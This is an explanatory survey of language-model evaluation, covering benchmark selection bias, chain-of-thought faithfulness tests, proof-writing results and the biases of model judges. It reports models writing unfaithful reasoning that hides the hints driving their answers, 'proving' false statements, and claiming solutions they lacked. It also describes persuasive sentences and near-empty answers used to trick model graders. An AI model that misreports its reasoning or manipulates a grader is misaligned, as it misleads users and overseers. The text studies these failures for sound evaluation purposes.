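Readers can correct for selection only if the report describes what its developers tried. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and groups next to each standard error, along with paired differences between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for small benchmarks and releasing prompts and full outputs. According to a checklist reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), authors should also state which source of variation their error bars cover and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. With ten runs, confusing the two changes the apparent uncertainty by a factor of about three.

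The min-p and prompt studies suggest some further items:

- how many prompts, temperatures, harnesses and training runs the developers tried, including those they dropped;
- whether they chose among them using the test questions or separate ones;
- how much tuning each rival method received;
- the result for every question, so that others can make paired comparisons.

A reader who knows the number of runs and their standard deviation can estimate how much reporting only the best run inflates the score. On average, the best of ten equally good runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the settings differ in quality, part of the best run's lead is real, and subtracting the full amount overcorrects.

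Developers can avoid this problem by running the winning setting again, because the new score doesn't depend on how many other settings they discarded. Using new seeds is enough to remove the effect of lucky samples, but they also need new questions to find out whether the setting happens to suit the original ones.

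## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Benchmarks usually score only final answers, but most current models also write out their steps. A reader who finds the steps convincing may conclude that the model reasoned. That conclusion holds only if the steps are correct and the model used them to reach its answer.

### Validity and faithfulness

Nwadike and colleagues call a chain of thought valid if each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer.

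| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | It writes 740 + 148, adds the two numbers and answers 888. | It remembers 888 and writes 740 + 148 above it. |
| Invalid | It writes 740 + 158 by mistake, adds the numbers and answers 898. | It writes 740 + 158 by mistake but answers 888, which it remembers. |

The two valid chains have identical text. A reader can work through the steps to check that they are valid, but can't tell from the text whether they are faithful, meaning that they produced the answer. There is a visible sign of a problem only in the last case, because 740 + 158 is 898, not 888.

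A model's written steps can be faithful, meaning that they produced the answer, and still be recited. If a model reproduces a textbook solution line by line, each line may depend on the one before it, and the answer may depend on the last line. To find out whether the model is reciting, a tester has to change the problem and see whether the steps change with it.

### Correct answers from faulty steps

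A final answer is much easier to get right by accident than the argument for it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work on this, including a study by Nguyen and others (not the group that developed min-p) in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their written steps. Some of this earlier work found that the gap grew with model size, but *Stress-Testing* found a smaller gap for the largest and best models.

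One common shortcut is to check a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues. The pattern can fail, as with $n^2 + n + 41$, which is prime for every $n$ from 0 to 39 but equals 41 × 41 when $n$ is 40. Still, on a question that only requires a number, such a guess often earns full marks.

Other faulty arguments leave out the hard part. One problem in *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems, is to prove that no group of 396 elements is "simple". A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and it is simple if it can't be broken down into smaller groups. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 assumed that a simple group of this size exists, added up the elements in certain subgroups and got 593. It treated this as a contradiction because 593 is more than 396. But an element in two subgroups would be counted twice, so the argument only works if the subgroups don't overlap. The model never proved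 that they don't, which is a difficult and central part of the problem.

### Full proofs in 2025

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that did well on final answers could also write proofs. The tests used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and began within hours of their release. Eleven reasoning models tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution out of seven points, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

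Leading models were already about as good as top human competitors at contests with numerical answers. But on the proofs, seven of the eleven models scored 2.0 points or less, and together those seven produced only one perfect solution in 168 attempts. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points, or 30%.

Calculation errors were rare. The most common errors were logical, such as steps that didn't follow or essential claims that a model called trivial and skipped. A model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human competitors usually know when they haven't.

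On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number meets the condition, but then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. The training may have contributed to this error. Reinforcement learning rewards a final answer that a program can find, so developers teach models to put it in a box.

Comparing USAMO scores with scores on numerical contests overstates the difference between answering and proving, because the USAMO problems are also harder. A cleaner comparison would grade the answer and the proof on the same problem. Contamination may also have raised the higher scores, since Petrov and colleagues added the four best models after their initial grading, when solutions were already online. They count one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems were public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the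 same group, reports a best score of just under 5% among models released before the contest.

### Full proofs in 2026

The 2025 scores are badly out of date. The table gives some results from *Beyond Benchmarks*, which covers models available by May 2026. For the last column, the researchers altered statements from new research papers to make them false, then asked the models to prove them. A model passes if it doesn't claim to have a proof.

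| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements not "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5's proofs earned about 41 of the 42 points. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that the best of 340 human competitors scored 35 and the median was 6. Six problems are too few to rank the models reliably, but the spread is large. Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but about 21 points lower on proofs, so a final-answer score is still a poor guide to the quality of the steps.

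The results on false statements show that a text that reads like a proof is weak evidence of valid reasoning until someone checks it. Any "proof" of a false statement must contain an invalid step, yet Claude Opus 4.6 presented such a proof in over 95% of cases. Even GPT-5.4, which wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, did so in 62%. These failures partly reflect a tendency to agree rather than an inability to reason, because a prompt that requests a proof encourages the model to accept the false premise.

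The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Official graders gave the system 30 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, although model graders had rated those two proofs more highly.

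Weaker models still fail on the hardest problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the same olympiad in which a complete proof earned seven points and anything less earned none. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, but models below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all eighteen runs. Research mathematics is harder still. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level questions in the second round of a test called First Proof.

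Getting single steps right is also much easier than assembling a whole proof. *ProofGap* (2026) asked models either to fill one gap in a formal proof or to complete the whole exercise, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both filled 87.9% of the gaps, but they completed only 21.4% and 13.9% of the exercises. If every exercise had twelve gaps and a model had an independent 87.9% chance of filling each one, it would complete about 21% of the exercises. To complete an exercise, models also have to decide which intermediate results they need, which filling a single gap doesn't test.

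A valid proof for a new problem is strong evidence that the model didn't recite a stored answer, because the proof itself is the answer. It matters little whether the model found the steps in the order it presents them. Faithfulness matters more when the answer is a number, a letter or a name, which a model could get in one way and justify in another.

### Cutting the chain, inserting an error and planting a hint

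Testers can't see which information a model relied on, but they can change its written steps or the prompt and check whether the answer changes.

In a truncation test, the tester cuts the chain short and asks for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the chain as after all of it, the remaining steps probably didn't produce it. Mo and colleagues interrupted chains in this way, as described earlier, and found that the later steps changed many answers. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered it or worked it out internally before writing much, and the later steps may still be a useful check.

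In an error-insertion test, the tester changes a step and lets the model continue. In the multiplication example, the tester could replace 148 with 158. If the model then answers 898, it used the altered number. If it still answers 888, it may have ignored the written steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The tester has to read the continuation to find out, but even that may not show which happened, because a model can correct a mistake without mentioning it. A model that catches the error is reasoning better than one that follows it, even though its chain is less faithful.

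The third kind of test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and leaves the chain unaltered. Suppose a model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then caused at least 40 of every 60 B answers, or two thirds. If only 15% of the chains that end in B mention the professor, the hint changed the answer without being mentioned in at least about 52% of those chains.

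In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and others found that a model's explanation could be a rationalization, shaped by features of the prompt, that left out what had driven the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and others shortened chains, paraphrased them and inserted errors. According to Nwadike and colleagues, the answers could stay the same despite substantial edits. The models in these two studies had no special training to write long chains. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran the hint test on reasoning models. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that these models also rarely mentioned the hints that influenced them.

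Zaman and Srivastava (2025), whom Nwadike and colleagues cite, object that such tests assume the written steps didn't affect the answer if they leave out the hint. A hint can affect the answer through the written steps. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for B, which may then lead it to choose B. The chain doesn't mention the professor, but the model might not have chosen B without the chain. A tester could check this by copying the chain into a prompt without the hint and seeing whether the model still chooses B.

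Zaman and Srivastava also report that models look much more faithful by other measures, some of which allow more samples. That part of the reply is weaker because a user usually reads only one chain. More samples give a model more chances to mention the hint, just as they give it more chances to get an answer right.

Developers can also train models to depend more on their written steps. Nwadike and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including one that penalizes a model for giving the same answer after its reasoning is altered. A faithfulness result for one model may therefore not apply to another.

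### Writing as an aid to memory

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that answers more questions correctly with a long chain of thought than without one has reasoned its way to the extra answers. It used questions that need almost no reasoning, such as the year in which somebody received an honour. Three models that can answer with reasoning on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) answered 1,000 questions from each of two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, without a search engine.

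Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both collections, for values of $k$ up to 100. In some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Luck could explain part of the gain on questions about dates, since a model that guesses many different years in 100 samples will sometimes include the right one. Luck is a less likely explanation for EntityQuestions, where Gekhman and colleagues chose question types with many possible answers.

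They then checked whether the gains came from the few questions that do need several steps. To summarize the effect of reasoning, they used

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\,g_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

where $g_k$ is the relative gain in pass@k. If reasoning raises pass@k from 40% to 60%, for example, $g_k$ is 0.5. Three quarters of the weight falls on values of $k$ above 50, so $\Omega$ mostly measures what a model can reach in many tries. The gain was no clearer on questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones. There were few such questions, however, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

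#### Filler text

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the chain mattered by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows the share of single answers that were correct. The figures for ordinary chains come from a separate part of the study, so the comparison is approximate.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
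|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler tokens contain no information about the question, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute. Earlier studies, including the one by Lanham and others, had found no benefit from filler in models without reasoning training.

Part of the gain could have come from switching reasoning on, if the model had more practice in that mode. But a single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so length also mattered. Results on SimpleQA-Verified improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

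One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a search it couldn't carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered correctly after filler of the same length, but not after a single "Let me think." The original reasoning apparently helped only because of its length.

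#### Related facts

Filler never matched full reasoning on pass@k, so the content of the chains must also have helped. Gekhman and colleagues had a language model list the facts in each chain and remove any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Given only this list, Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably better than with filler of the same length, even with reasoning off, and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. They call this effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

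In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. It answered incorrectly with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning off, it also named the tenth king correctly when given a list of the first nine, but it named the seventh when given filler of the same length.

This example is less clearly pure recall than the one about Pennington. Listing kings and counting to ten is a short procedure whose result would change if the question asked for the eighth king. But the model recalls each name on the list rather than deriving it from the others.

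Gekhman and colleagues conclude that related facts account for most of the benefit of reasoning. Their results for many samples support this better than the table does. In the table, filler alone provides 77% of the gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions. The facts seem to matter most for answers that the model rarely produces. Whether facts or filler helped more, the model got better at retrieving what it had already learned, so a long chain before a correct answer doesn't prove that the model inferred the answer.

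#### False facts in the chain

When a model relies on its own list of facts, false ones can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every chain. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

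Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared chains for the same question and found a smaller difference. Its size is uncertain because they measured it by the slope of a fitted line and some questions had as few as ten chains of each kind. Chance errors in such small groups flatten the line even when false facts have no effect.

Keeping only the reasoning chains whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filtering has little direct use, since anyone who can check every fact with a web search could look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest rewarding correct facts during training.

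The experiments with filler and facts used a single model and factual questions rather than mathematics problems, so we can't tell from them how much of a chain's benefit on a hard mathematics problem comes from recall.

### Computation that the chain leaves out

A model may compute an answer even when its written steps don't show how it did so. Suppose a model multiplies 37 by 24 internally by taking 37 × 25, which is 925, and subtracting 37. It then writes the schoolbook method, 740 + 148, because most worked examples in its training text look like that. The written steps are false as an account of how the model computed the answer, but it did compute it. If it also gets 38 × 24 and other new products right, it is unlikely to be recalling particular answers, whatever steps it writes.

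A model can do only so much this way, because many sequential problems are too long for a single forward pass. Nwadike and colleagues also cite a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under idealized conditions, a model that writes $t$ tokens can carry out any computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A model following 500 moves in a puzzle, where each move depends on the last, has to store intermediate positions somewhere, and the written text is the obvious place.

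On such tasks, a model that gets new problems right must have used its chain for at least part of the work. Filler can't replace the chain, because a repeated sentence can't record where a piece is after move 200. This makes long chains on hard problems more trustworthy than short explanations of easy answers. But the argument only shows that the text carried some of the computation. A chain can still leave out a hint the model used, include steps that did nothing, or present a guess as a deduction. The argument also fails if the model has seen the problem before, because remembering an answer takes no more steps for a hard problem than for an easy one.

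### Evidence from inside the model

In principle, a model's internal activity could show directly whether it recalled an answer or computed it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* looked for such a sign in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. The study represented the model's activity on each question as a list of 1,024 numbers. It subtracted the average list for the factual questions from the average list for the mathematics problems to get a direction, then scored each question by how far it lay along that direction. This score alone sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly.

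A program that looked only at which words the questions contained sorted 96% of them correctly. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the direction may mostly reflect the subject. The study also measured the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the score shows at most what kind of question the model had read. A mathematics problem the model has memorized would probably still score like other mathematics problems.

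The direction also changed with training. In a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, a new direction separated the two groups just as well. Its average similarity to the old one was about 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A detector built for one version of a model may therefore not work on the next.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Park and others (2026) trained one simple classifier to read the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from a model's internal activity, and another to read the answer the model would choose. They then adjusted the activity to bring the model's choice into line with the correct answer, which closed the gap between the two. A model can therefore hold information that its answer doesn't reflect, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information came from memory or from computation.

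In a more direct test, researchers would train a model until it had memorized some problems, then compare its activity on those with its activity on new problems in the same wording. Vocabulary could no longer explain a difference. They would then have to change the activity and see whether the model lost the memorized answers but could still solve the new problems.

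## Model judges and plausible but wrong reasoning

A test with many samples can produce thousands of written solutions, far more than experts have time to check. Researchers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

A judge's errors can hide recitation. A model that applies a familiar method where it doesn't work will often write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. If the judge accepts the argument, the test counts the answer as correct.

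### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

When scoring, a judge sees a single answer and gives it a mark, such as a number from 0 to 5 or a pass or fail. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. In reference-based judging, it sees an answer alongside a correct one and decides whether the two agree.

In pairwise judging, the judge doesn't have to decide what deserves a 4 out of 5, but the winner can still be wrong. If two models answer 37 × 24 with 898 and 868, the judge has to prefer one of them, even though the correct answer is 888. A reference answer makes the task much easier, since the judge can compare 898 with 888 without multiplying. But it doesn't show whether the steps are sound, and an essay or a legal judgment has no single correct text to compare with.

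### Order, length and authorship

A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose the answer in a certain position, such as the first. Testers measure this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If one answer is better and the judge's choice changes with the order, one of its two verdicts must be wrong.

Position bias was the best-known flaw of early judges. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), it has almost disappeared from judges of 2026. None of the five recent language models in that study had a position bias, but all five had a length bias in at least one test. An answer's emotional tone and appeals to authority still affected their verdicts.

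Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer is often more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by using some pairs in which the longer answer contains filler and others in which the shorter one is missing material. Most of its five judges tended to favour length, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise answers. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five correctly chose the longer one 88% to 100% of the time.

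*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, all of which scored below 0.011, but warns that this result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. The studies measured length bias differently, so the same judge could pass one test and fail another. Judges seem to do worse when answers involve images. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), such judges were more sensitive to length than to order.

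Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026), is less consistent. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to give their own answers higher scores, but in *Judging the Judges*, preferences varied between models and didn't always favour the judge's own family. A judge that scores its own answer highly isn't necessarily biased, because the answer may be better.

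Judges can share errors even when they don't favour themselves. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites work by Rao and Callison-Burch on a specialized judging model called Jev. When Jev made its most confident mistakes, language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict about 96% of the time, so asking a second model would have caught few of these mistakes.

A judge without any of these biases can still be bad at recognizing correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* also measured agreement with the known labels on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like the adjusted self-agreement score described earlier, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.309, GPT-5.4 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.875. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, these scores correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, 80% and 94%.

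### Judging an answer with its reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether a judge does better when it can read the reasoning behind an answer. Ten models judged the same answers twice, once without and once with the chain of thought that led to them. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions, and got 23.2% of them right.

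The study reports each type of error as a share of all answers, which makes the judges look more accurate than they were. For example, when Qwen3-8B judged answers without seeing the reasoning, the wrong answers it accepted made up 38.2% of all answers. Only 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 38.2/76.8, or 50%. The table gives the converted rates for four judges. Each cell shows the rate for the answer alone, then for the answer with its reasoning.

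| Judge | Answers passed | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly everything it judged. One question was who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" is. The chain of thought put the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent account of the wrong woman. Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges accept such chains because each step fits the one before it, even though the first is false.

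Such a judge makes a test for recitation almost useless. In the earlier invented example, a reasoner answers an altered question correctly 80% of the time and a reciter 10%, a likelihood ratio of 8. If Qwen3-8B grades the answers without the reasoning, the reasoner passes 78% of the time and the reciter 53%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5. If the reasoning is included, they pass 94% and 87% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.08. A pass then raises the probability of reasoning from 50% to only 52%.

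#### Whether strong judges benefit

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to assess answers more accurately. Claude's verdicts were right 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it. But 76.8% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right that often. Claude was stricter when it saw the reasoning, which helped because most answers were wrong. If half the answers had been right and the judges' error rates on right and wrong answers had stayed the same, seeing the reasoning would have lowered Claude's accuracy from 81% to 74% and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 73% to 76%.

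Claude's results also vary with the model being judged, and the study doesn't explain why. Without seeing the reasoning, Claude passed 43.0% of the answers from Qwen3-8B but only 14.0% from Qwen3-14B and 11.8% from Qwen3-32B, although the larger models were right more often. The gap between Qwen3-8B and the two larger models is too large to be chance with 500 answers, and at least as large as the effect of showing the reasoning.

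The wording of the instructions may explain some of the rejections. Judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge could reject an answer it assessed as probably right. A chain of thought that goes back and forth between 1957 and 1958 could reasonably lower a judge's confidence in 1958. The judges also had to give their verdicts without writing out any reasoning.

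Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers against reference answers. Its grading mistakes and any outdated reference answers affect all the error rates.

#### Mathematics and better-written chains

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted more wrong answers when it was shown the reasoning: 26 of 30, compared with 12 without it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94.0% of the answers in the set were right and, with the reasoning shown, it accepted 99.0% of all answers.

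The test with 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems is more informative. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers when it was not shown the reasoning and 59 when it was. GPT-4o accepted one without the reasoning and six with it. Its overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, so reading the steps did not help it here either.

The strong judges did much worse on Natural Questions when the answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which was right 46.4% of the time. When the judges could read its reasoning, GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose from 17% to 87% and Claude's from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong. A judge's error rate therefore depends on which model wrote the text as well as on the judge.

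Whether the judge had written the answers seems to have mattered little. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after answering, and 61.7% when it judged them later with the reasoning shown. Qwen3-14B passed 62.6% of the same answers, also with the reasoning shown.

#### Irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what the judges responded to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into each chain of thought and left the answer unchanged. One such sentence said that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In another version, one of the four was false. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right, and the table shows how many the judges passed.

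| Judge | Original reasoning | True sentences at the end | True sentences at the start | One false sentence at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 39.2% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both the fluency and the factual accuracy of a chain. The effect of fluency is much clearer. Putting four irrelevant but true statements at the start lowered the pass rates of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o by about 30 points each, while making one of those statements false lowered the rates by another 2 and 5 points, respectively.

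More false sentences didn't always lower the rates further. GPT-4o's pass rate fell to 7.8% in the next-to-last version and rose to 23.4% in the last, which was supposed to contain only false sentences. But in the appendix's prompts, the last version has three false claims and the one before it has four, so the two labels may be swapped or the prompts may contain a misprint.

A lower pass rate here doesn't mean better judging. With the original reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 already rejected at least 45% of the right answers. With the irrelevant true sentences at the start, it passed only 1.0% of all answers, so it rejected at least 97% of the right ones.

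### Persuasive wording

A model, or the person using it, can also add sentences meant to influence the judge. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked the results. Fourteen model judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The seven types of persuasion included flattery, pity, a claim that an expert had approved the solution, and an appeal to consistency, which told the judge it had always supported this kind of reasoning.

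Persuasive appeals led every judge to give some wrong solutions higher scores. The appeal to consistency had the largest effect, raising GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8%. GPT-4o was the most robust, with increases of up to 4.2%. Larger models weren't generally more robust. The appeal to consistency raised Qwen2.5 72B's scores by 3.0% to 5.4%, and the 14B version's by 1.6% to 3.4%. Telling the judges to resist persuasion only partly reduced the effect.

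These effects are small compared with the judges' usual leniency. Even without persuasion, Qwen2.5 72B scored the wrong solutions at about 3.5 out of 5 on five of the six benchmarks. A solution with a single error deserves some credit, but a reader who took 3.5 to mean "mostly right" would be misled far more by that score than by the 0.1 or 0.2 points that persuasion added. Hwang and colleagues also averaged each technique's effect only over the cases in which it raised the score, which makes persuasion look more reliable than it was. Pleading for pity lowered Qwen2.5 72B's scores on all six benchmarks.

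Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that model judges sometimes give credit to near-empty answers, even when the judges have a reference answer.

### A Polish legal examination

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts, and candidates for membership have to write a legal judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 examination. The official committee marked the models' judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same texts, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

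| Model | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The two sets of marks were much closer for language. The committee gave the texts 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8. The committee admitted that the texts at first looked like real judgments. On a closer reading, it found citations of laws that don't exist and provisions applied to the wrong issue. GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

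The committee knew that the texts came from AI models, which may have made it harsher. That could explain its lower marks, but not why it put 29 points between the best and worst text when GPT-4o put only 5. The committee found the judgment by Bielik, a small Polish model, incomprehensible in places, but GPT-4o gave it 85. With only three texts and one model judge, already an older model, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a model judge can mark badly even when it has a list of criteria and the correct analysis.

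### Reasons that follow the verdict

Judges usually explain their verdicts. These explanations can be unfaithful in the same way as any other chain of thought, though a detailed one can make the verdict look more trustworthy. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with pairs of summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. They told the judge that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older summarizing program, then swapped or replaced these labels.

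Both summaries had the same content, so the labels should not have affected a judge that assessed only the text. When the researchers showed false labels first and then revealed the true ones, the five small judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Their explanations also changed with the labels, even when the verdict stayed the same.

The size of that change is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations, on a scale where 0 means identical. Under their formula, the two explanations would be close to opposites, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

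Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made some problems worse. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 9% to 14% of verdicts shifted towards it, compared with 4% to 11% without the criteria. Making the judges first write down evidence with quotations, then score only from those fixed notes, reduced the shift to 2% or less.

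Part of this improvement came from judges correctly calling equal summaries a tie. They almost never did so when asked directly, but did so 82% to 94% of the time with the evidence-first method. However, a judge that calls more ties may also miss real differences. The study covers only summaries and gives no margins of error.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true score from the share of answers it passes. Call that share $p$, and let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of right answers that it accepts. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, so $1 - Sp$ is the false-positive rate. The answers it passes are a mixture of right and wrong ones:

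$$p = \theta\,Se + (1 - \theta)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this 1978 formula. Testers estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correctness they know, and report a confidence interval with the corrected score.

The formula works badly for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. With the reasoning shown, Qwen3-8B has a sensitivity of 0.957 and a specificity of 0.143 on Natural Questions. The formula therefore divides by only 0.100, which multiplies any error in the pass rate by ten.

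| Observed pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 86% | 3% |
| 88% | 23% |
| 90% | 43% |

With 500 answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the pass rate and about 14.5 points for the corrected score. A 95% confidence interval for a corrected score of 23% would therefore extend about 28 points in each direction, even if testers knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. For Claude, the standard error of the corrected score is 3.6 points. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the score can't be corrected because the formula would divide by zero.

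The correction also fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose testers calibrate Claude on Qwen3-8B's answers with their reasoning, then use it to grade DeepSeek-V3.1's. Claude passed 69.8% of those, which the formula corrects to 128%, but the true score was 46.4%. A score above 100% is obviously wrong, but a smaller change in the error rates would produce a wrong score that looks reasonable. The calibration set therefore has to contain answers from the model under test, in the same form the judge will see when grading.

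### Selecting among samples with a judge

A judge's false positives matter more when it chooses among many samples. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, each independently of the others. If a model draws 20 samples and all are wrong, the judge accepts at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, so someone who reports any sample the judge accepts will usually report a wrong answer.

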